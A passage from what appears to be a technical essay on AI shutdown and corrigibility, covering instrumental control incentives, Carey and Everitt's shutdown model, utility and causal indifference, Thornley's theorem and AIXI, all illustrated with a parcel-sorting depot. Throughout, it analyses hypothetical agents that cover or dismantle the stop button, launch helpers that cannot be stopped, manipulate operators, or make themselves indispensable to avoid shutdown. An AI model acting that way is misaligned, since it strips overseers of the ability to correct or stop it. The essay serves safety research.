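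Halpern proves that anything that passes the but-for test is an actual cause, and an actual cause always has a path to its effect. So if there is no path, there is no actual causation and the but-for test fails too. In FROZEN, DRIFTING, CONFINED and SUCCESSOR, there is no path from the agent's later commands to the bins. This is the most reassuring result a diagram can give operators, as long as nobody has left out an arrow. If there is a path, the other two questions remain open.

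Actual causation is a poor test of whether an agent is disabled because it depends on what the agent happened to do on one occasion, while the definition of disabled compares probabilities across policies. For example, if the agent that can reverse a coin flip it can't see does reverse it, the agent is an actual cause of the parcel landing in one bin and not the other, but each bin still has a one-half chance under every policy. Operators need the actual cause to decide which machine to blame for a lost parcel, but they should check whether a stop button worked by intervening on the agent's commands.

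Whether an event counts as an actual cause can also depend on how the variables are chosen. In a well-known example, an engineer flips a railway switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Halpern finds that the flip didn't cause the arrival if a single variable records which track the train took. The flip did cause it if "took the left track" and "took the right track" are separate variables, because we can then undo the flip while holding "took the left track" at "no", and the train doesn't arrive.

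BACKED UP works the same way. If we replace B with a variable that indicates which machine sorted the parcel, the agent's sorting no longer counts as a cause, because holding that variable at "the agent" puts the parcel in the bin whatever we do to A.

Halpern would discount the second verdict on the railway because it relies on a scenario less normal than what happened, in which the switch points left but the train doesn't take the left track. One could similarly discount a scenario in which a working backup ignores a parcel. But people disagree about what is normal, and Halpern and Hitchcock designed their account so that people who disagree can reach different verdicts from the same rules. The definition is also still changing. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists a series of refinements, including one from 2025 for models in which the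 rules themselves involve chance.

### When an agent gains by using a path

If a causal diagram has a path from an agent's decision through the stop button to the agent's utility, the agent might gain by influencing the button. Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* to test whether it does. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because some are more interesting than others. They also affect clicks by changing the reader's opinions, for example by making the reader angrier and easier to predict.

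To isolate the second route, imagine that the reader sees the posts the system really chose but holds the opinions that some other posts would have produced. If the expected number of clicks differs, the system's influence on opinions matters to its success. In general, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, there is some other decision d for which

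E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Here o is what the agent observes and U is its utility. U_{X_d} is the utility it would get if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision.

Suppose the sorting agent can cover the stop button at no cost, and the operators will press the button if it doesn't. In the depot where a press leads to FROZEN, the best policy is to cover the button, and that policy is worth 10. If the agent still covers the button but the button is set to "pressed", the state it would have had without the cover, the value falls to 0, so the agent has an incentive to control the button. Where a press leads to SUCCESSOR, the value falls to 8, so the agent has the incentive there too. In BACKED UP, the value stays at 10, so the agent has no such incentive even though the same path exists.

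The incentive can also favor a press. In the depot where operators install a faster sorter once the agent is off, the best policy is to leave the button uncovered, which is worth 12. If the button instead takes the state it would have had under the cover, the value falls to 10. The definition uses "≠", so it covers both preventing and causing a press. Unlike a shutdown incentive, an instrumental control incentive requires the agent to be able to influence whether the button is pressed.

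Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram is compatible with an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it has a path from the decision through X to a utility node. "Compatible" means that at least one set of rules for the diagram produces the incentive. Designers can therefore use the arrows alone to rule out an incentive, but not to prove that one exists or to tell how strong it is. FROZEN and SUCCESSOR are both compatible with the incentive, though the agent stands to lose 10 in the first and only 2 in the second.

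This suggests that designers can remove an incentive by removing the path. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the reader's original preferences. Changing the reader's opinions then does not increase the system's reward.

An agent with no instrumental control incentive on a variable might still change it as a side effect. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), adds the concept of an *impact incentive*, which exists when every optimal policy changes a variable by more than a chosen amount compared with some baseline policy. If the fastest way to sort parcels also wakes the neighbours, the sorting agent has an impact incentive on their sleep but no instrumental control incentive, although the distinction matters little to the neighbours.

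Carey also shows that an incentive can appear or disappear depending on how we draw the same system. For example, suppose a program estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the whole program as an agent that maximizes reward, it may have an incentive to control the next state of its surroundings. If we draw only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the next state is a side effect and the agent has no incentive to control it, even though the program behaves the same way. So a diagram with no path to the stop button is reassuring only if the agent's boundary is drawn sensibly.

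### Carey and Everitt's shutdown model

Carey and Everitt use these diagrams to work out what would make an agent safe to shut down. Their model has five main variables, with a path running through them in order:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

D₁ is the agent's first decision, which may influence the people overseeing it. H is their instruction, where H = 0 is a request to shut down and H = 1 is permission to continue. D₂ is the agent's decision whether to obey. S indicates whether the agent has really shut down, and S = 0 requires that any successors have stopped too. U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. Unlike the utility node in an ordinary influence diagram, U is not necessarily what the agent is pursuing.

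Keeping D₂ and S separate lets the diagram represent an agent that tries to obey but can't, because its first decision created a successor that won't stop.

The running example is a chatbot built to keep people talking. The user is equally likely to want the conversation (L = 1) or not (L = 0). The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user, which would flip the user's instruction, and then whether to continue the conversation. The user gets 1 from a wanted conversation, −1 from an unwanted one and 0 if the chatbot shuts down.

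| Chatbot's policy | Utility if L = 1 | Utility if L = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, then obey | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Manipulate, then obey | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Manipulate, then do the opposite of the instruction | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the second policy, the chatbot follows the user's instruction but has first made the user give the wrong one, so obedience isn't enough. Carey and Everitt therefore set three conditions.

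**Obedience** means that the agent certainly shuts down on request:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The intervention makes this condition strong because it includes requests in situations where the overseers would never make one. An agent therefore can't pass just because nobody has yet tested it. A weaker version covers only requests that can occur under the agent's policy.

**Vigilance** is a condition on the human, which the agent has to preserve. Let i be the information the human has when giving the instruction. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever it would be better than letting the agent continue:

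if E[U | i] < E[U_{S=0} | i], then H = 0.

U_{S=0} is the utility the human would get if an intervention set S to 0. The human may request shutdown when it isn't needed, but must always request it when it is.

**Caution** means that shutting the agent down would not leave the human worse off than neutral on average:

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, it could rewire a hospital so that the ventilators fail when the agent stops, which would give a vigilant human good reason not to stop it.

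An agent that meets all three conditions is *shutdown instructable*, and Carey and Everitt prove that any such agent is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. The proof considers two cases. When shutdown would be better than continuing, vigilance ensures that the human requests it and obedience ensures that the agent complies, so the human gets the utility of shutdown. When continuing is at least as good as shutdown, the human gets at least that utility whether or not the agent shuts down. The human's expected utility is therefore at least what it would be if the agent always shut down, which caution ensures is at least 0.

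The guarantee is about the total, so it permits some unpleasant behaviour. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human might rightly let it continue.

### What if people change their minds?

In the table above, the third policy does as well as the first, but only because the chatbot correctly guesses what the user wants. Carey and Everitt call such a policy *shutdown aligned*, because it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone tells it to. But if the user only wanted the chatbot to do as it was told, this policy would give them −1, while shutting down would give them 0.

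Carey and Everitt describe what has gone wrong by building on an idea that Turner proposed in 2020. A policy is *non-obstructive* if people do at least as well under it as they would if the agent shut down (E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]), even after a change in what they want and how they give instructions. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

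One half of the theorem follows from the reasoning about benefit. The other half holds because any gap can become harmful. If there is even one situation in which the agent might ignore a request, there could be people who would make a request there and lose an enormous amount when the agent ignored it. This is why the definitions require certainty, but that requirement is very hard to meet because no real person is vigilant with a probability of exactly 1.

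This theorem does not depend on caution, so the agent that rewired the hospital could still count as non-obstructive. It avoids being turned off because people do better with it running than with it off.

Vigilance and caution also depend on the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes the agent's reward subject to the three conditions, and it produces a shutdown instructable agent whenever one is possible. But designers who could write down the true utility could tell the agent to maximize it, and would have much less need for a stop button. The conditions are more useful as a target for methods that approximate them, such as penalties for large or irreversible effects.

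### The meaning of S

Obedience depends on S, a variable in the model, but not on anyone's values. The description of S implies that S isn't 0 in SUCCESSOR, because a program that the agent started is still running. It doesn't settle whether S is 0 in CONFINED, where the agent can still work a lamp, or in BACKED UP, where it can still sort parcels. The model therefore assumes some definition of when an agent has been disabled.

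The proof that shutdown instructable agents are beneficial works whatever S means. Suppose S recorded only whether the lamp was lit, and the lamp mattered slightly to the human. An agent that always switched off its lamp on request would be obedient, and a human who asked for this whenever darkness was better would be vigilant. The conclusion would still follow, but obedience and vigilance would do almost nothing to protect people. It would depend on caution, which would now require that people come to no harm on average while the lamp is dark and the agent is still at work.

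The theorem therefore still holds if S is poorly defined, but we then have to rely more on the agent's general good conduct and less on the stop button, which was supposed to make that conduct less critical.

Whether an agent is cautious can also depend on which condition S = 0 stands for. If the depot sorts medicines for a hospital, people might die under FROZEN, while every parcel would still arrive on time under BACKED UP. The same agent could therefore be cautious when S = 0 means BACKED UP but not when it means FROZEN.

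### Utility indifference and causal indifference

Two of the methods that Carey and Everitt analyze are meant to make an agent indifferent to the instruction it gets. Both start with one reward for the agent's ordinary work and another for shutting down, such as a penalty of k if it doesn't shut down. The methods differ in how the agent weighs the two rewards when making its first decision.

*Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, pays the agent compensation after a shutdown request, so that it expects the same total whether or not the request comes. The agent therefore gains nothing by preventing or causing one. When making its first decision, it maximizes

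E[work | H = 1],

the expected reward for its ordinary work given that no request comes.

*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, has the agent choose its whole policy to maximize

E[work | do(H = 1)] + E[shutdown reward | do(H = 0)].

The agent plans for both instructions but gains nothing by influencing which one it gets, because the interventions fix H in each half of the sum. In the diagram, both methods cut the path from D₁ through H to the agent's reward.

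Suppose that before anyone touches the button, the sorting agent can launch a helper that nobody can switch off. The helper raises the value of carrying on from 10 to 11. But if a request comes, S can't be 0 because the helper is still running, so the agent receives a penalty of, say, 100.

| | Launch the helper | Don't launch it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of work if no request comes | 11 | 10 |
| Reward for shutdown if a request comes | −100 | 0 |
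| Compensation under utility indifference | 111 | 10 |
| Total after a request, with compensation | 11 | 10 |
| Score under causal indifference | −89 | 10 |

Under utility indifference, the compensation cancels the penalty. The agent expects 11 with the helper and 10 without it, whatever the instruction, so it launches the helper. Under causal indifference, nothing offsets the penalty, so the agent doesn't launch the helper. Any penalty above 1 would be enough to prevent the launch here. So only causal indifference gives the agent a reason to stay able to shut down. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) identifies the demand about successors as the one that the designs of Soares and colleagues provably fail to meet.

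The same problem affects the stop button itself. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey points out that an AI system might find a slightly better use for the button's parts. Suppose the sorting agent can use them to raise the value of its work to 10.1, and a simple version of utility indifference gives it a reward of 10 for shutting down once it has reached a situation where someone can press the button. The agent will dismantle the button before reaching that situation. Carey suggests setting the reward to the value the agent would expect from avoiding shutdown, here 10.1. That removes the gain from avoiding a press, but the reward has to match the value of every such opportunity.

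The agent's plan also depends on whether "given" means conditioning on H = 1 or intervening to set it. If operators press the button only when they see smoke, learning that nobody will press it is evidence that there is no fire. An agent that conditions on H = 1 will therefore plan for a depot that isn't on fire. Under do(H = 1), the button stays up whether or not there is smoke, so the agent has no reason to ignore the risk of fire.

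Carey and Everitt prove that each method works under certain assumptions, if the penalty is large enough:

| | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Holds after every first decision that is best if no request comes | Holds under every policy that is best by the agent's objective |
| Ability to shut down | Remains after every such first decision | At least one obedient policy exists |
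| Requests | Both instructions are possible under every policy | No assumption |
| Caution | Every policy is cautious | Every policy that is best by the agent's objective is cautious |
| What follows | The agent obeys the requests that occur | The agent would obey any request |

Causal indifference requires a much weaker assumption about the agent's ability to shut down, because the agent itself will look for an obedient policy if one exists. With utility indifference, designers must ensure in advance that no action the agent might choose first would leave it unable to obey.

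The assumption about vigilance is almost the same for both kinds of indifferent agent, and it is the weakest point. An agent with no reason to change the instruction may still have another reason to do things that confuse the person giving it. Carey and Everitt give an example in which the agent earns a small bonus for manipulating its operator. The operator requests shutdown exactly when they want it unless they are manipulated, in which case they sometimes fail to request it. Both kinds of agent manipulate the operator to get the bonus, and the operator's average utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

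Causal indifference also gives an agent no incentive to tell its operators about a problem that would make them press the button, although it would shut down properly if they did. Thorstad's restatement of the shutdown problem drops the usual ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage such a request. That seems right if, for example, the agent has noticed smoke.

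## Where the tests disagree and what each implies about avoiding shutdown

The tests described so far disagree about the depot, partly because of what the state includes and what the agent can see. To compare them fairly, we assume the state includes the belt, the parcels, the lamp and a record of which machine sorted each parcel. We also assume the agent's sensors record all of this at every step and its policies can react to the readings.

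| Condition | Can anything still change? | Does the reachable set depend on the policy? | Can the agent bring about any state? | Is empowerment above zero? | Does intervening on the policy change the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FROZEN | No | No | No | No | No |
| DRIFTING | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| CONFINED | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SUCCESSOR | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| BACKED UP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

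Operators who require that nothing can change will count only FROZEN as disabled. If they compare reachable sets or measure empowerment, they will also count DRIFTING and SUCCESSOR, and if they look only at the reward, they will count all five. Full control is useless as a test here because the agent lacks it in every row. The agent also lacked it before the press, because it never decided which parcels arrive.

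DRIFTING and SUCCESSOR have identical rows, but they are worth 5 and 8 to the agent. CONFINED and BACKED UP also match each other, but they are worth 0 and 10. So you can't work out what the agent stands to lose from the five verdicts alone.

### Which verdicts imply which

If the reachable set depends on the policy, empowerment is above zero. Some state is possible under one policy and impossible under another, so the two policies give different distributions over what the sensors record, and an observer could learn something about which one the agent chose. Empowerment can also be above zero when the reachable set is the same under every policy. The dial that raises the chance of a correct parcel from 50% to 99% doesn't change which states are reachable, but it gives the agent about 0.29 bits of empowerment per parcel.

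The converse can fail even in a world without chance. Suppose two lamps flash in turn forever, and the agent decides only which one flashes first. Both lamps will flash whatever it decides, so the reachable set never varies, but the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. Timing affects empowerment because, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes explicit, empowerment in worlds without chance depends only on the states the agent can reach in exactly a given number of steps.

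If empowerment is above zero, something can still change. When only the present state is possible, the sensors record the same thing under every policy, so empowerment is zero. The converse fails in DRIFTING, where the belt changes but empowerment is zero because the agent cannot affect how it changes.

Full control also implies empowerment. If the agent can put the depot into any of n states by some fixed step, it has at least log₂ n bits of empowerment, which is above zero when n is at least 2. The converse fails because the lamp in CONFINED gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment without full control.

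If intervening on the policy changes the reward, empowerment is again above zero. The reward depends only on the state, so policies with different distributions over rewards must also have different distributions over states. This proof assumes that the sensors record the whole state. An agent that has lost its camera but can still move parcels can change the reward with zero empowerment. An agent can also have some empowerment but no influence on its reward, as in CONFINED and BACKED UP.

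Neither the reward test nor the comparison of reachable sets implies the other. The dial changes the reward but not the set, and the lamp changes the set but not the reward.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that empowerment is sometimes a guide to what an agent could gain when nobody knows its reward. In a world with finitely many states, a state's empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to an unknown reward, as long as the distribution of possible rewards favours no direction over another. If the distribution does favour some directions, an empowered state may allow no adaptation at all. In continuous worlds, an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment and almost no ability to adapt. In CONFINED, a simple case of the same problem, the switch would be useful to an agent that might turn out to care about lamps, but this agent is known to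 care about parcels.

### The same reward under every policy, but how much?

In each of the five conditions, every policy gives the same distribution of rewards, so the condition has a fixed value, D, which the agent can't change once it is there.

The definition of disabled only compares the agent's policies with one another, so it doesn't determine D. If the agent received an extra 0.3 per step after the press whatever it did, its policies would still all score the same, but D would rise by 3.

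Even the strictest test leaves D open. FROZEN is worth 0 because this agent earns its reward when parcels arrive. Suppose it instead earned 1 for each step on which the right bin was full. If everything stopped while the bin was full, FROZEN would be worth 10, the same as staying on.

The shutdown incentive is the value of staying on minus D, or 10 − D in the depot. It also determines how much the agent would sacrifice to stay on. If the agent has a probability p of staying on, it expects

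10p + D(1 − p).

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4 × (10 − D) to the agent's expected reward, so the agent would give up at most that much immediate reward to make the change.

| Condition | Value when disabled (D) | Shutdown incentive | Most the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FROZEN | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| DRIFTING | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| CONFINED | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| SUCCESSOR | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| BACKED UP | 10 | 0 | 0 |

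In FROZEN, the agent would give up the reward for four correctly sorted parcels to improve its chances this much, but in BACKED UP it wouldn't give up any reward.

The shutdown incentive can also be negative. If the successor earned 1.2 per step instead of 0.8, D would be 12 and the incentive would be −2. The agent would then prefer to be disabled, and would give up as much as 0.8 to lower its chance of staying on from 0.9 to 0.5.

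If the agent keeps some influence over its reward after the press, D is the value of its best remaining policy. In DRIFTING, for example, a dial that the agent can still turn raises D from 5 to 9.9 and cuts the incentive from 5 to 0.1. Adding options after the press without changing anything else can't lower D, so it can't strengthen the incentive to avoid the press. This is awkward for operators, because a shutdown that removes more of the agent's options may give it more reason to resist.

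These calculations use the agent's actual reward, whereas Turner and colleagues' result about end states concerns most of the rewards it might have had.

### Thornley's First Theorem

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley published his First Theorem, which sets out conditions under which an agent will act on a shutdown incentive by interfering with its stop button. The theorem applies even to agents whose preferences don't come from adding up rewards.

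In Thornley's setting, the agent can try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or try to cause a press. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, which is lowest if it tries to prevent one and highest if it tries to cause one. The agent shuts down immediately after a press and otherwise keeps running.

The theorem is about preferences between *prospects*, which are probability distributions over complete histories of states and actions. It has six conditions, all of which Thorstad restates:

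- **Menu-independence.** The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Better chances.** If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.
- **Indifference to shifts.** If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
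- **Backward induction.** It predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
- **Indifference to attempted manipulation.** It doesn't care in itself whether it tried to influence the button, only about what follows.

To see how the argument works, suppose the probability of a press is 0.1 under Prevent, 0.5 under Leave and 0.9 under Cause.

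1. By backward induction, the agent treats each action as a gamble between a pressed prospect and an unpressed one.
2. The three pressed prospects differ only in what the agent earlier tried to do to the button. It doesn't care about that, so it is indifferent between them. The same goes for the three unpressed prospects.
3. The three actions therefore amount to a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of the same unpressed prospect, with the same pressed prospect otherwise.
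4. If the agent prefers the unpressed prospect, it wants the highest chance of it and chooses Prevent. If it prefers the pressed prospect, it chooses Cause.

With the depot's numbers, the expected value of each action is as follows:

| Condition after a press | Prevent | Leave | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| FROZEN | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| SUCCESSOR earning 0.8 per step | 9.8 | 9 | 8.2 |
| SUCCESSOR earning 1.2 per step | 10.2 | 11 | 11.8 |
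| BACKED UP | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two prospects, and even then the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. An agent that adds up rewards lacks a preference only when the two prospects are worth exactly the same. If the backup controller dropped one parcel in a hundred, BACKED UP would be worth 9.9, and the agent would choose Prevent. A proposal discussed later avoids the need for equal values by giving agents preferences only between histories of equal length.

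Even a slight preference is enough to make the agent influence the button, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward in this setting. If Prevent reduced the total by 1, the agent would still choose it in FROZEN, for a total of 8 instead of 5. With the successor that earns 0.8 per step, it would leave the button alone, for a total of 8.8 instead of 8. A more patient agent, with a discount of 0.99, would gain ten times as much from preventing the press, so it would choose Prevent in that case too.

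The theorem takes the pressed prospect as given. Operators who know only that a press will disable the agent can't tell which row of the table applies, so they can't tell whether to expect Prevent, Cause or neither.

### What if someone asks the agent to stop?

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out how an agent might respond to a request. He gives the example of a dog that picks something up on a walk. Left to itself, the dog prefers to eat it, but once its owner has said to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. Thorstad argues that the theorem describes only the first kind of preference, because nobody in Thornley's setting has asked the agent to shut down.

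So Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may request shutdown. A request could change the agent's choice in two ways.

One way is to change its beliefs. Suppose the sorting agent counts a fire as a loss of 200 and thinks there is a 1% chance that carrying on will start one. Staying on is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9, so it prefers that to FROZEN. The operators then ask it to stop, which they do in 90% of the cases where a fire is coming and 5% of the cases where none is. The request raises the agent's estimate of the chance of a fire to about 15%, so staying on is now worth about −22. The agent now prefers to be off, even though it still has no aversion to manipulating buttons.

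The other way is through respect for the person asking. An agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between two histories in which it was asked to stop, one where it blocked the button and one where it pressed it. It therefore violates the theorem's last condition, so the argument no longer applies.

Thorstad also asks a narrower question than Thornley. Writers who warn of existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, use the shutdown problem to answer the objection that people could turn off a dangerous AI. That objection only requires the agent to shut down when asked, and not prevent the request, when carrying on would lead to catastrophe. An agent that ignores the button until it has sorted one more parcel fails Thornley's version of the problem, but that is weak evidence that it would ignore a warning of catastrophe.

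Thorstad argues that getting from the theorem to that conclusion requires showing that agents will be badly confused about what people want, or largely unconcerned with it, even after an emphatic warning. He says it isn't enough to show that they sometimes do things people don't want, because the dog in his example is also disobedient at times, but "he will not eat me".

### Replies open to Thornley

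The belief argument works only if the agent cares about the danger that the request indicates. Suppose the sorting agent cares only about parcels, so a fire matters to it only because it would stop some parcels from being sorted. After the same request, staying on is still worth about 8.5 to this agent, so it blocks the button. The agent that minds fires learned the same thing from the request, but it will now cause a press. Both agents satisfy the theorem's conditions before and after the request.

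A second reply is that an obedient agent may still try to prevent requests. In Carey and Everitt's diagram, the agent's first decision comes before the human's instruction and can influence it. Suppose an agent obeys every request but doesn't care why people make them. If a request leads to FROZEN, the agent would accept a loss of up to 4 to cut the chance of a request from 0.5 to 0.1. Thorstad's version of the problem rules out preventing requests, so the agent's respect for people has to include letting them make requests, which obedience alone doesn't guarantee.

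Thorstad supports the belief argument with the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In this game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Its goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) explains the game with Russell's example of a robot, Rob, that might book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of the booking's value to Alice is spread evenly between −40 and 60, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

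The advantage of asking shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth points out that Rob may also mishear the answer. With these numbers, booking outright is better if Rob has a chance of just over 1.2% of mistaking a yes for a no, and the same chance of mistaking a no for a yes.

Neth's other objection is that some agents don't always value information. The standard proof that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to get information, because it might mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for mistakes in its updating.

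Even an agent that fully shares a person's goals may bypass that person if it knows something they don't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine an AI helping a user delete files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. Old code fails harmlessly on the new system, but new code crashes the old one. The best average payoff is 1 if the AI always waits for permission, but the average rises to 1.75 if it runs old code immediately and waits only with new code. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the human more information makes the AI defer less.

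The sorting agent could also have private information. If it knows that the smoke the operators saw is steam from a kettle, their request is no evidence of a fire. But these complications matter less in the catastrophic cases that interest Thorstad. The larger a loss is, the less likely it needs to be before an agent should stop, provided the agent counts it as a loss. If the sorting agent counted a fire as a loss of 10,000 instead of 200, a 1% chance of one would be enough.

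Thornley and Thorstad therefore disagree mainly about what training makes agents care about. Thornley doubts that developers could reliably train an aversion to manipulating the button. Thorstad answers that they would need to train this aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop. He is right that the theorem doesn't show agents will be willing to do these things. But his argument relies on agents caring about people's wishes, which also needs to be shown.

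### Choosing a test

To check whether a stop button worked, operators should apply the definition of disabled directly, by varying the agent's commands. If they haven't settled on an outcome, they can start with the whole state. If all the agent's policies give the same distribution over the whole state, as in FROZEN, DRIFTING and SUCCESSOR, the agent is disabled with respect to every outcome that depends on the state. If the distributions differ, as in CONFINED and BACKED UP, the operators have to decide whether the difference matters.

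Checking whether anything can still change is a better way to find leftover programs. It is the only test in the table that distinguishes SUCCESSOR from FROZEN, but someone then has to find out what is causing each change.

The controllability Gramian is the better choice for a machine with speeds, weights or temperatures. Empowerment, measured at the operators' sensors, is more useful for comparing many systems quickly. Before a system exists, designers can look for paths in a causal diagram.

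None of these tests predicts whether an agent will resist shutdown. To predict that, operators need to estimate how much the agent values staying on and how much it values the condition that follows a press. They can then work out how hard the button should be to tamper with. If tampering would raise the agent's chance of staying on from 0.5 to 0.9, a lock that the agent must give up 3 units of value to defeat is enough in DRIFTING, SUCCESSOR and BACKED UP. In FROZEN and CONFINED, the agent would give up as much as 4 units, so the lock needs to require more than that.

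## How formal models represent being off, and the incentives that follow

In the depot, the value of being disabled, D, depends on what happens after the press, because parcels can still reach their bins. Many formal models of shutdown leave out what happens afterward. They represent "off" in one of three ways: the interaction between the agent and the world ends, everyone receives a fixed payoff, or something overrides the agent's actions. This choice alone can determine the shutdown incentive. In SUCCESSOR, for example, the agent's program keeps earning 0.8 per step after the press. If the model ends at the press, none of that reward counts, so D is 0 and the incentive is 10. If the model assigns a payoff, D is whatever number the modeller chose. If the model only overrides the agent's commands, the rewards keep arriving, so D is 8 and the incentive is 2.

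### When the interaction ends

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn to do anything. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, together called a *percept*. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, giving simpler ones more weight, and updates these weights as percepts arrive. It always picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is not computable, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) stresses, so researchers use it to prove results about agents rather than as a design.

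Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing percepts, either because they halt or because they get stuck in an endless calculation. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance. The probabilities that such a program gives for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. For example, it might give 0.6 to "a parcel arrives" and 0.3 to "no parcel arrives", which leaves 0.1 unassigned. An assignment of probabilities that may add up to less than 1 is called a *semimeasure*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats a semimeasure as a description of a random sequence that may be finite or infinite.

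*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies. AIXI needs a new percept before it can choose its next action, so if none arrives, it never acts again.

They compare this with a more familiar way to model death, as an absorbing state in which the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. If the reward in that state is 0, the two models are equivalent for any agent that maximizes value. The proof has three steps:

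1. Take an environment with a shortfall and add a "death" percept with a reward of 0.
2. Give this percept the missing probability, and make it repeat forever once it has appeared. The probabilities now add up to 1.
3. Compare the value of any policy in the two environments. Value is a sum of discounted rewards, each multiplied by its probability. Histories without the death percept have the same probabilities as before, and the death percept adds only zeros, so the sums are equal.

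An agent that models the world with semimeasures therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, even though nobody chose that number.

### Subtracting 2 from every reward

The zero matters because it stays fixed when the other rewards change. Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its true environment. If its rewards are never negative and it has some action worth more than 0, it never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

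Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but in the depot example it can. Suppose a press leads to FROZEN and we subtract 2 from every reward, so that a sorted parcel earns −1 instead of 1.

| | Original rewards | After subtracting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying on | 10 | −10 |
| Value of off, if the interaction ends | 0 | 0 |
| Value of off, if it is a state with its own reward | 0 | −20 |
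| Shutdown incentive, if the interaction ends | 10 | −10 |
| Shutdown incentive, if off is a state | 10 | 10 |

If off is a state with its own reward, that reward also falls by 2, and ten rewards of −2 total −20. The agent still prefers staying on by 10. If being turned off instead ends the interaction, there are no later rewards to reduce, so off is still worth 0 and the agent now seeks it.

Which model is right depends on why the rewards changed. If the designers only changed the scale, the off state's reward should change with the others. But suppose they subtract 1.1 from the agent's reward at each step for the electricity it uses. Staying on is then worth −1, while being off is worth 0 because it uses no electricity, so the agent should prefer to be off.

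Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, because an agent that prefers death would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself further. Designers would not need to specify forbidden actions or enforce rules against them. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design. The safeguard also depends on how the agent represents shutdown. If it learned to treat being off as a state that keeps giving a reward of −2, the same rewards would make it resist shutdown.

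### Why surviving looks like safety

AIXI acts in an unknown environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying. Martin and colleagues prove that this estimate tends to zero as the agent survives, even if the true risk never changes.

For example, AIXI might consider two hypotheses, one in which it has a 10% chance of dying at every step and one in which it sees the same percepts in the same proportions but can't die. If AIXI finds them equally likely at first, each step it survives multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 0.9. The probability of that hypothesis falls to about 26% after 10 steps and about 0.5% after 50. Only AIXI's death would be evidence for the first hypothesis, and AIXI can't learn from its own death.

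This applies only to risks the agent actually takes. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can stay where it is, which is perfectly safe, or jump off a cliff, which is certainly fatal. It never jumps, so it never sees evidence that would make the cliff seem safer. According to them, AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it cannot die.

An agent that reasoned this way and had survived many real chances of being shut down would come to expect that nobody will ever press the button. It would then give up very little to disable the button, but it would also have no reason to prepare for a press, such as by keeping the belt clear so it can stop safely.

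### Death or ignorance?

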